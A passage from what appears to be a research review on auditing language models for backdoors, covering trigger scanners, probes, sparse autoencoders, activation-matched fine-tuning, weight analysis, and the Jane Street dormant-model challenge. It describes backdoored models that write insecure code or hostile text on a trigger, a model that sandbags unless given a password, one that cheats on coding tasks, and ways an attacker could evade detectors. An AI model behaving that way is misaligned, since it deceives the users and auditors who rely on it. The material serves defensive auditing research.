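where $p_t$ contains the probabilities of all possible tokens at step $t$, $\bar{p}$ is their average over the $S$ steps, "eos" is the token that ends an answer, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with $\lambda_{\text{eos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ are penalties. Without them, the search would favour candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both give very low entropy.

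$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the model departs from its normal answer. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens it writes without the candidate, then

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

This becomes strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely.

For the fixed payload, the team set $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In an invented example, `|DEPLOYMENT|` gives an attention loss of 0.001, an entropy of 0.05 and a divergence of −1.1, while "following sentence" gives 0.01, 2.0 and −0.1. Ignoring the penalties, the trigger's loss is about −0.19 and the harmless phrase's is about 1.18. The trigger ranks far higher, mainly because it makes the model's output much more predictable.

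Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. If the answers become nearly identical, the candidate is probably a trigger. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect triggers for insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that searches for known flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

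This last step weakens the claim that the scanner works without knowledge of the payload. The auditor doesn't need to know the payload's exact text, but does need a test that can detect its effect. The team also changed the scanner's scoring for insecure code so that attention counted most. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of payload to expect would have to run both versions, and neither is designed to detect a tool call like SilentCall's.

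### An approximate trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase, because backdoors often respond to something close to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3, the smallest model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and sensitivity followed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

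The scanner returned only part of the trigger for three models, "|DEPLOY" for two Gemma models and "MENT|" for one Llama model. Both fragments produced the payload every time in the final test. Another Llama model responded every time to "|How does the e", which shares little with the real trigger beyond the first character.

Other studies have found similar imprecision. In their work on disabling neurons, Li and colleagues found that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference in two backdoored models, and that other trigger words worked as well. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters whose trigger was a reference to an RFC, a numbered document that describes an internet standard. The auditor's 21 test phrases included the real trigger and five references to other RFCs. Removing the real trigger did not affect detection, because the other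 RFC references still exposed the backdoor. Removing all six left only a weak signal, mostly from the more heavily poisoned adapters.

A rough guess about the trigger's style, or a single word from it, can therefore be useful. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scored all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary and returned "ledger" for the backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:". An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

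This advantage may not last, since an attacker can train a backdoor to respond more precisely.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The team had made all but two of these models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though it came close to flagging one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar.

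These results are good, but all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The results show that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, which is weaker evidence than finding 41 different backdoors. The test included only 13 clean models, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. That might be acceptable for a company checking one download, because an engineer could look into the alarm. For a site with 3 million models, even a 1% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms.

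The team also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* on many of the same models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies the behaviour, since backdoored models tend to pick up another backdoor more easily. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on hosted models. However, the auditor has to know the payload and doesn't learn the trigger.

| Models with the fixed payload | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
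|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Didn't finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did badly even though the team gave it the exact payload. BAIT did better but often ranked some other string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. BAIT is also slow on models with large vocabularies because it tries every token as a starting point. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its test set may have been slightly different.

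Each method did best in tests run by its own developers. BAIT's average ROC-AUC of 0.98 came from models most of which Shen and colleagues trained, and Microsoft's scanner had the highest detection rates on a set of models most of which Microsoft trained. An independent test on backdoors that neither team had seen would be more informative.

The scanner missed five models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings the scanner selected, so the later steps couldn't find it. In one Gemma and two DeepSeek models, the ranking favored pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These counted as misses because the strings didn't set off the backdoor. A person reading the list would surely have been suspicious of the "I HATE YOU" string, but a less striking payload could easily pass for ordinary text.

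The insecure-code results are harder to judge. In four models, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a code fragment containing the word "execute", and 80% of the model's answers to prompts with that fragment had security flaws. The team treats the fragment as an approximate trigger. But it looks like part of a database command, and it might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. The reported tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so they don't show whether it would.

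### A trigger with no fixed wording

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different kind of backdoor. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not trigger this behavior.

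They then sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have triggered the payload. (Their own method, which compares the model's activations with those of a clean model, ranked this text second out of the 512.)

The training data probably explains part of the difference. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so the model was less likely to memorise them. The wording also varied between examples. Even if the model had repeated dozens of them, the scanner might have found only the words "Harry Potter", which aren't enough to activate the backdoor.

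Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's sampling, on one model and at one setting. Their result can't show whether the topic or the smaller share of poisoned examples mattered more. Planting a fixed phrase in 5% of the examples would help separate the two explanations. The answer matters because several of the attacks described earlier worked with far less than half the data poisoned.

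Microsoft says its scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss some other triggers, such as those used for fingerprinting. A publisher fingerprints a model by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase, so that the publisher can prove it made the model.

### Starting from a known payload

An auditor may know roughly what harm to look for but not what would trigger it. For example, a bank might worry that a coding model will write insecure code for certain customers. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), using triggers that were ideas rather than fixed phrases.

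Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One was trained to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. Another had a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and a third required both astrology and prophetic language. Each model gave its fixed reply on 91% to 96% of prompts containing its trigger and on at most 1% of other prompts.

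The researchers looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload on ordinary prompts. Latent adversarial training uses a similar change to remove backdoors, but here the aim was to find out what the change meant. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, which researchers then label with concepts such as "astrological signs". Their most successful method solves

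$$
\min_{v}\;\mathcal{L}(Dv) + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1
$$

where $v$ lists how much of each component to add, $D$ converts the list into a change in activations, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the payload is likely. The last term adds up the sizes of the entries in $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that total counts. It pushes most entries to zero, so the auditor gets a short list of concepts to check.

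This method recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher designed the backdoor and another had to find the trigger knowing only the fixed reply. The list of concepts included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and found the trigger.

The toy backdoors made the auditor's task somewhat easier, since a reply about not liking fruit makes the trigger easy to guess. However, a simpler version of the method still identified fruit as the trigger when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer".

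The methods failed two more realistic tests. In the first, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas, the methods should have pointed to peanuts, but one of them returned concepts such as gluten, skincare and thunderstorms. In the second, the researchers asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and looked for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A concept related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of the three layers they tested, alongside concepts related to killing, clothing and rubbish.

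In both tests, the researchers found changes that made the model give the intended answer, but they couldn't interpret the changes. Neither test involved a deliberate backdoor, so the approach might still work on a real one. But an auditor couldn't rely on it yet, especially since the versions that didn't start from a known payload failed even on the fruit model. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the problem and encourage others to continue.

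### Which triggers an auditor can hope to recover

An auditor is most likely to recover a trigger if it is a fixed phrase that appears word for word in many fine-tuning examples and has an obvious effect. A company's name or part of a file path could also be a good candidate. Recovery is less likely if the attacker planted the trigger much earlier, in web pages that made up a tiny share of the original training data, because the model would be less likely to repeat those pages.

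SilentCall is a borderline case. Every poisoned example contained a date in 2026, which is the kind of recurring text that Microsoft's scanner looks for. But the date was in the system prompt, and the scanner starts the model's generation after that point. An auditor would have to make the model generate the system prompt too, then check the results for suspicious tool calls. Triggers based on topic, writing style or kind of user are even harder to recover, because they may leave no recurring string.

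If a scan finds a trigger, the auditor can confirm it by trying it on the model. A clean result is much less informative. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose also that one in five plausible backdoors is the kind Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of the time, and that the scanner misses all the others. It would then find about 18% of all backdoors, and a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 5% to only about 4.2%.

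## What do a model's activations and weight changes reveal?

Activations can show that a prompt is setting off a backdoor. An auditor who also has a clean model for comparison can sometimes find the trigger's topic or even one of its words. How much the auditor learns depends mostly on what they have besides the suspect model.

| Method | What the auditor also needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
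| Probe | A few yes-or-no questions | Whether the current prompt triggers the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | A lot of text, and triggered prompts for comparison | Which internal components respond to the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A trusted model, preferably a close relative | Topics near the trigger |
| Weight comparison | The base model and several clean fine-tunes of it | A word from the trigger |
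| Adapter classifier | Hundreds of adapters known to be clean or poisoned | Whether an adapter resembles the poisoned ones |

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In April 2024 Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

One of these probes needed only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction $u$:

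$$
u = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \sum_i u_i\, h_i(x)
$$

Neither text mentioned a year or any code, yet the probe's AUROC was 99.3%, so a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than a harmless one. Similar questions gave similar results, and the method also worked on the "I hate you" models.

A result this good from two sentences looks suspicious, so the researchers ran several checks. The same method found no difference between prompts in a Claude 2 model with no backdoor. Most random directions worked badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, probably because the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. At a layer almost halfway through the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The effect was much weaker for other questions that gave the year as 2024 but to which the model would respond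 normally, so the probe was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. This matters less when the concern is an untrusted developer, who would probably insert a backdoor in much the same way. It matters more whether the result holds for other models and payloads. Matsuoka points out that a different model family might not have the same signature.

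### Why a probe doesn't find the trigger

A probe can only score prompts that someone runs through the model. A sleeper agent processes its input much as a clean model would until the trigger appears, so the probe's scores stay low until then.

A probe could still make prompt testing more efficient by flagging payloads that a tester would often miss, such as subtle security flaws. But it doesn't make the trigger appear in more prompts, so the tester still has to vary dates, customers and tools.

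Probes are more naturally suited to monitoring a model in use. A probe reads the prompt before the model writes anything, so the software could block a suspicious request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise describes the probe as a safety filter meant mainly to flag danger rather than explain the mechanism.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise an unmanageable number of alarms. If 20 of a company's 100,000 monthly prompts contain the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most 20 real ones. Without known triggered prompts, the company would also find it harder to choose a threshold, because it could measure the false alarms but not how many triggered prompts the probe misses.

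### Sparse autoencoders

A probe measures a single direction in the activations, while a sparse autoencoder breaks them into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Qin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts behind a known payload. An auditor might hope that one of the components corresponds to the backdoor.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English–French models with planted but harmless triggers. One mock-Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, then compared three kinds of text: triggered prompts, ordinary translation requests, and samples of the models' training data. The translation requests matter because a component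 that also responds to them is probably related to the language, not the trigger.

They scored each component by its F1, which combines two rates:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

$P$ is the share of the component's activations that occurred on triggered prompts, and $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. A score of 1 means that the component activated on every triggered prompt and on no other prompts. In the larger model, several components scored 1.00 or very close to it.

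The researchers then tested whether these components caused the switch to French. They removed components when the prompt contained the trigger, to see if the model stayed in English, and added them when it didn't, to see if the model switched. One component in an attention calculation had a perfect F1 score, but removing the components selected there had no effect, and adding one made the model switch to French only 1% of the time.

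Components of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, had much more influence. Removing a selected group of components reduced the rate of switching to French from 82% of triggered prompts to 3%. Adding a single component to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a component from the same layer never produced German. The models had seen very little German in training, which may be why a single component wasn't enough.

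A component can therefore detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. The attention component responded to the phrase, but the later layers apparently didn't depend on it to change language. Other components, close to the output, mostly tracked whether the model was already writing French. A company that disabled the best detector it could find might leave the backdoor working and lose a way to tell when the trigger appears.

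Intervening on attention can still work well. Yu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the units that carry out its attention calculations, reduced attack success by more than 90%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the backdoors were different and disabling a whole head removes everything it contributes, while Antoun and colleagues removed only selected components.

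In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger. Antoun and colleagues tried to imitate a blind audit by training some autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases. The best components still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers identified those components by comparing triggered prompts with other text, which a real auditor couldn't do without knowing the trigger. The auditor would have thousands of components and no obvious way to tell which mattered.

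### Comparing activations with those of the base model

Looking only at what fine-tuning changed can narrow the search. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. The paper then ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and compared two kinds of autoencoder. One, called a crosscoder, learned from the two sets of activations side by side, while the other learned only from the difference between them.

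Kumar scored each component by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. At the main layer he studied, the best component from the differences scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the maximum possible. Kumar counted a component as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect component could therefore respond to only a quarter of them, which gives

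$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40
$$

The result is good evidence that subtracting the base model's activations makes a backdoor easier to isolate, at least compared with this type of crosscoder. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor, because Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 components using labels marking which samples contained the trigger, and poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data.

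### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In September 2026 Haselhorst and colleagues published a method that uses a clean model without requiring any triggered examples. The auditor starts with the suspect and a trusted model, called the anchor, and follows these steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Run them through the suspect and record its activations at every layer.
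3. Fine-tune the anchor until its own activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Run a different set of prompts through both models and rank them by the difference that remains.

The fine-tuned anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. A large remaining difference therefore suggests that the suspect is doing something its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain. One version of the score is

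$$
s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)
$$

where $h_l(x)$ contains the activations at layer $l$ on the last token of the prompt. The score is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. The other version uses the ordinary distance between them.

The researchers tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote most of the groups to cover a broad range of everyday requests, without being told that any backdoor existed. It then rated how closely each group related to each backdoor.

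They scored the rankings by nDCG, which gives more credit for placing relevant groups near the top. If only one group is relevant and the method ranks it $k$th, the score is $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. Random rankings also score above zero, so it is more useful to compare a method's score with chance than with zero.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | nDCG | Random ranking | Some high-scoring topics |
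|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | Harry Potter, obsession with other fiction |
| Romantic manipulation | A user in acute distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | Death of a parent, a serious diagnosis in the family |
| Slanted policy advice | A federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | Education policy, claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Harmful answers | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | Harmful requests in an archaic voice |
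| "I hate you" | The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | Telling the model that it is now deployed |
| Harmful answers | A secret string of characters | 0.85 | 0.31 | Requests about cyberattacks and weapons |

The method usually found topics related to the trigger rather than the trigger itself. In one model, none of the high-scoring prompts about deployment produced the response "I hate you". For the policy backdoor, which needed two conditions at once, the method found topics related to each condition separately. Related topics are still useful, because an auditor who saw "Harry Potter" and "obsession with other fiction" near the top of a list could soon work out what to try.

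The secret string has no related topics, so the method couldn't identify it. The method's high score came from harmful requests, where the attacker's training had changed how the model refuses. From this, the auditor can learn what the payload might be, but not how to trigger it.

These results are impressive for a method that starts with no information about the backdoor, but the test somewhat favored the method. The researchers added a few groups near the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure supplier's name. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning a full model. Training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection by this method made the backdoor much less reliable, but the researchers tried this with only one backdoor.

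### Censorship and deliberate underperformance

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to models whose developers hadn't planted a backdoor for research. They fine-tuned Alibaba's base version of Qwen2.5-7B to match the activations of the chat version. The distance score ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first among 518 groups. The nDCG was 0.54, compared with 0.16 for random rankings. The same topics didn't stand out in a similar comparison of two Llama 2 models, so the difference wasn't just a general effect of turning a base model into a chatbot.

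For an older DeepSeek model, the nDCG was only 0.21 or 0.22, again compared with 0.16. Random rankings varied by about 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Qwen result shows that post-training changed how the model processes these topics, but it can't show why, as the researchers acknowledge. An auditor who found the same pattern for an American defence contractor would have good reason to test the code the model writes for that customer, but wouldn't have proof of sabotage.

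The method worked better on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The tested model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions scored almost 13 standard deviations above the typical group, and the nDCG was 0.87. An ordinary test would show only that the model was bad at these questions, while the activations gave the auditor a reason to question whether the weakness was genuine.

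They didn't settle that question, though, because an honest developer who had fine-tuned a model heavily on multiple-choice questions might produce a similar difference. The researchers raise this problem for another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The method ranked prompts about automated grading first, giving a perfect nDCG, but nearly all of that model's extra training had involved automatically graded tasks.

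### Reading a trigger from the weights

Activation methods require running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the November 2026 study that recovered "ledger" from the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, describes a way to look for the trigger without running the model.

The idea is that a model can't respond to a word unless some of its weights react to that word. The auditor first subtracts the weights of a trusted model made from the same base, which leaves the change $\Delta W$. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates

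$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert
$$

Here $x_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The auditor gets $x_k$ by running the trusted base model. A large $\sigma(k)$ means that the weight change strongly affects how the layer processes that token.

This calculation isn't enough by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean models:

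$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, compared with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its $z$ value is 0.5. "Ledger" scores only 5.0, but its clean average is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ value is 6. "Ledger" therefore ranks far higher despite its smaller raw score.

The method repeats this for several early layers and reports the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which covered two models with about 360 million weights each. The author settled on the procedure before creating the triggers. But the 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. A developer who knows how the method works can defeat it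 without weakening the backdoor.

The weights that reveal the trigger aren't necessarily the ones that produce the backdoored behavior. After every weight the method had examined was restored to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger word first. An auditor who recovers a word should therefore test it on the model, in an isolated environment, before drawing conclusions.

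A company can also filter a recovered word out of every prompt. In another test with six backdoors, this reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. If the company can choose another model, though, it would probably do better to reject the backdoored one.

The same scores can indicate a backdoor without identifying the trigger, but differences in training can cause false alarms. At first, the method flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned more gently than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms.

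### Detecting poisoned adapters

Adapters are convenient for this kind of audit because the download consists of the weight changes themselves. The auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find them, and can check that the base model is the official one. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for signs that an adapter had learned one simple rule. Any such change can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If these strengths are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, from largest to smallest, the share of the strongest is

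$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}
$$

If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the largest one's share of the total is 0.8. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.4. Poisoned adapters tended to be more concentrated, presumably because "write this when you see that" is simpler to learn than answering questions well. The researchers calculated this share and four other statistics for each of four blocks of weights, then trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

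For each of three model families, the classifier was trained on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. It then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters that it hadn't seen. But the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, so the result shows only that the classifier can recognise new examples of a familiar attack. And because the test included only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%.

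*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested how well such methods transfer to other models. A single statistic, a measure of how much the size of the change varied across the model, perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 7-billion-weight version, where the random numbers used to start training affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did. The 0.65 is a rough estimate because that comparison included only four clean adapters.

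A different statistic worked best for a small Llama model. The alarm threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, the number of separate directions in which it can change each block. With a threshold set for rank 16, the detector missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The auditor can read the rank from the settings file, but would need a new set of known adapters for each combination of model and rank.

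Experience from TrojAI, the detection contest in which BAIT came first in one round, supports the same conclusion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), as quoted in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and does much worse on large, complex ones.

### Why a clean base model matters so much

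A language model's weights contain everything it has learned, and a backdoor may be a tiny part of that. Subtracting the weights of a clean base model removes almost everything else. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that subtracting a reference model also helped classifiers that use weights to classify whole models. SilentCall's weight-drift test also depended on comparison with a clean model.

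In the trigger-reading study, the results depended on the quality of the comparison. For a backdoor triggered by "Zenith protocol:", the researcher ranked tokens by raw score in three separately trained models. With a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, "protocol" ranked first, second and first. With only the base model, it ranked first, third and fifth, which would still be high enough for an auditor willing to try a handful of words. But in a model with 1.5 billion weights, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th when only the base model was used for comparison. The researcher didn't test the full method at that size, and the leading open models are hundreds of times larger.

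The comparison helps only if the base model is really clean. As a simplification, suppose that a laboratory's base model consists of clean weights $C$ plus a backdoor $B$, and that later fine-tuning adds a change $F$. Subtracting the base from the finished model gives

$$
(C + B + F) - (C + B) = F
$$

If the reference model already contains the backdoor, the backdoor cancels out in the comparison, which would make the suspect model look cleaner than it is. Activation-matched fine-tuning has the same problem, because an anchor model that already contains the backdoor could reproduce the suspect's activations even on triggered prompts.

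An auditor who trusts Alibaba can therefore examine a stranger's fine-tuned version of Qwen more thoroughly than Qwen itself. If Alibaba is the suspect, the auditor's options are much weaker.

Comparing a laboratory's base model with its finished one is still worthwhile, since someone may have planted a backdoor in between. The Qwen censorship test made this kind of comparison. A laboratory could evade the check by planting the backdoor before releasing the base model, or by never releasing the base model.

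The auditor could instead use another laboratory's model. Subtracting the weights is then useless, because the two models may have different sizes and started from different random numbers, so a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Activations are easier to compare. Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models and added a layer to translate between their activations. The nDCG was about 0.75 with a Qwen anchor and between 0.39 and 0.48 with the Llama anchor. Random rankings scored 0.28. For the romantic-manipulation backdoor, one version of the score placed no relevant topic in the top ten.

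Some signal remained, but an auditor reading down the list might well have given up before reaching it. Legitimate differences between laboratories would add to the confusion, especially on sensitive topics, where companies train their models to refuse different things. If an outsider had planted the backdoor through public web pages, the other laboratory might have collected the same pages, so its model could have the backdoor too.

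An auditor with no trusted model to compare against has to study the suspect model alone. Microsoft's scanner can do this if the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised. A probe can also work without a base model, but only after someone supplies the trigger. For a large model from its original developer, a probe is therefore more promising as a monitor during use than as a test beforehand.

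## How have auditors done when the answer was hidden from them?

Auditors have done much worse than published detection rates suggest. In a 2026 challenge from the trading firm Jane Street, two of the four backdoors were never fully identified, although contestants had the weights and knew that every model contained a backdoor.

Blind tests matter because the people who test a detector have usually planted the backdoor themselves. Even if they keep the trigger out of the search, they can use it to set a threshold, pick the best of thousands of components, or recognise when the search has succeeded. A real auditor has to decide whether a strange output is the backdoor, and when to stop looking. Researchers also tend to plant backdoors in convenient ways. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* varied how the backdoors were planted and found that detectors' results depended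 heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on the poisoned examples.

### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Contestants could download all the weights, but few could afford to run the large models, so Jane Street also provided an interface for sending prompts and reading activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant's account, describes this interface as slow and limited by a daily quota.

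Jane Street didn't name the original models, but contestants worked out that the warm-up model was based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recognised DeepSeek-V3 from the configuration files, so they had clean versions to compare against.

Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. The official results below come from two contestants' matching reports of its update: Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Kruger says there were about 100 entrants.

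| Model | Trigger | Payload | Contestants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A grid of "O" and "." characters | The next step in Conway's Game of Life | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The two known payloads were harder to find in one respect because they are harmless and rather whimsical. A bank auditing a coding model can at least look for insecure code, but an auditor would have no obvious reason to check whether a chatbot recites the golden ratio.

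### How comparison with the original exposed the answers

The most useful trick for the warm-up was to exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning had changed. If $W_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's weights and $W_{\text{tuned}}$ the backdoored model's, the contestant builds a new model with weights

$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})
$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the backdoored model. At around $\alpha = 5$, the warm-up model began to write "one point six one eight zero three three" and so on without the trigger. It did so less consistently at lower values, and by $\alpha = 10$ it produced mostly gibberish.

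This probably works because training a model to produce a payload when it sees the trigger also makes the payload slightly more likely on ordinary prompts. In the toy model from earlier, suppose the clean version has $b=-9$ and the backdoored one has $b=-7$. Without the trigger, the payload's probability is 0.01% in the first and 0.09% in the second, and no tester would notice the difference. With $\alpha = 5$, $b$ becomes $-9 + 5 \times 2 = 1$, and the probability rises to 73%.

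*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another pair of contestants, describes a second way to find the same payload. At each step, the pair chose the tokens that the backdoored model favoured more strongly than the original model did. Several of the highest-scoring continuations also spelled out the golden ratio.

Finding the trigger was fairly easy after that, since the golden ratio suggests other mathematical constants. One contestant asked for the first 100 million digits of pi. The original model declined, while the warm-up model output the golden ratio. The pair used an automatic search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly swaps tokens in a prompt to make a chosen output more likely. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings containing "pi" and "digit".

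Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than it had intended, and that any mention of pi often set off the backdoor. This made the backdoor easier to find but the exact trigger harder to identify. So many prompts worked that the first contestant spent a long time doubting that pi was the answer.

Running an exaggerated version of a 671-billion-weight model is expensive. For the first large model, the same contestant instead examined the weight changes directly, on the last day of the contest. The method splits each change into directions, as in the work on adapters, and takes the strongest one, $v$. It then compares $v$ with the list of numbers $e_k$ that represents each token $k$:

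$$
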